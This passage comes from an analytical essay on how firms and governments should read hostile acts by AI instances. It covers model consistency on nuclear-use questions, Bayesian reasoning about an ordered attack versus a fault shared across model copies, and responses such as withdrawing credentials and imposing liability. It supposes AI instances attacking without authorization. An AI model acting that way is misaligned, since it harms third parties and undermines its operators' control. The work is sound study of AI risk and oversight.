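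Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more consistent, mixing nuclear and non-nuclear answers on only 13 percent of questions. It also recommended actual nuclear use more often than any other model, though still in only 1.9 percent of answers. Adding copies of Gemini would create less risk that one of them disagrees with the rest, but giving each copy a veto would also provide less protection. Real advisers would talk to each other and might have different information, so these figures are only a starting point for the missing experiment.

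### How to read a hostile act by one instance

When one of firm A's instances does something hostile, firm B needs to know whether firm A ordered it and whether other instances are about to do the same. Among people, the answer to the second question usually depends on the first, since an officer who fires without orders reveals little about what his colleagues will do. But when the instances are copies of a model, whatever misled one may mislead any other that encounters it, so even an unauthorized act can be a warning about all of them. Firm B may therefore believe firm A's apology and still have good reason to close the system through which the instance acted.

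Many hostile acts by AI instances are also weaker evidence of an order than the same acts by people would be. Suppose firm B initially puts the chance that firm A has ordered an attack at 2 percent, and the chance that firm A's instances share a fault that is about to appear at 8 percent. Either would make hundreds of instances act at once. If hundreds then attack, firm B can rule out isolated slips, but the chance of an order is only 20 percent, because a shared fault was four times as likely to begin with. If the attackers were hundreds of separate human units, firm B might have put the chance of a shared fault at 0.1 percent, and the same observation would make an order about 95 percent likely. People who study armies and navies are used to inferring an order from joint action, as with the Soviet freighters that turned back in October 1962.

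Firm A's response is often more informative than the hostile act itself. Firm A can withdraw an instance's credentials in minutes, so firm B should become much more suspicious if the hostile acts continue for hours after it complains. A prompt halt is reassuring but doesn't settle the matter, since firm A could have ordered a brief attack and planned to blame a subagent. As with spoilers, that excuse is also less believable if firm A has advertised tight control over its system.

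Making firm A liable for the damage whatever the cause would also leave it little to gain from disguising a deliberate attack as a slip. In the lawsuit, firm B could ask firm A to withdraw the claim, pay firm B's legal costs and show the record of what the fifth subagent had been told, and countersue only if firm A refused. Two governments in a nuclear crisis would find this harder, because the damage may be too great to repay and each may fear that it will lose the chance to strike back if it waits for an explanation.
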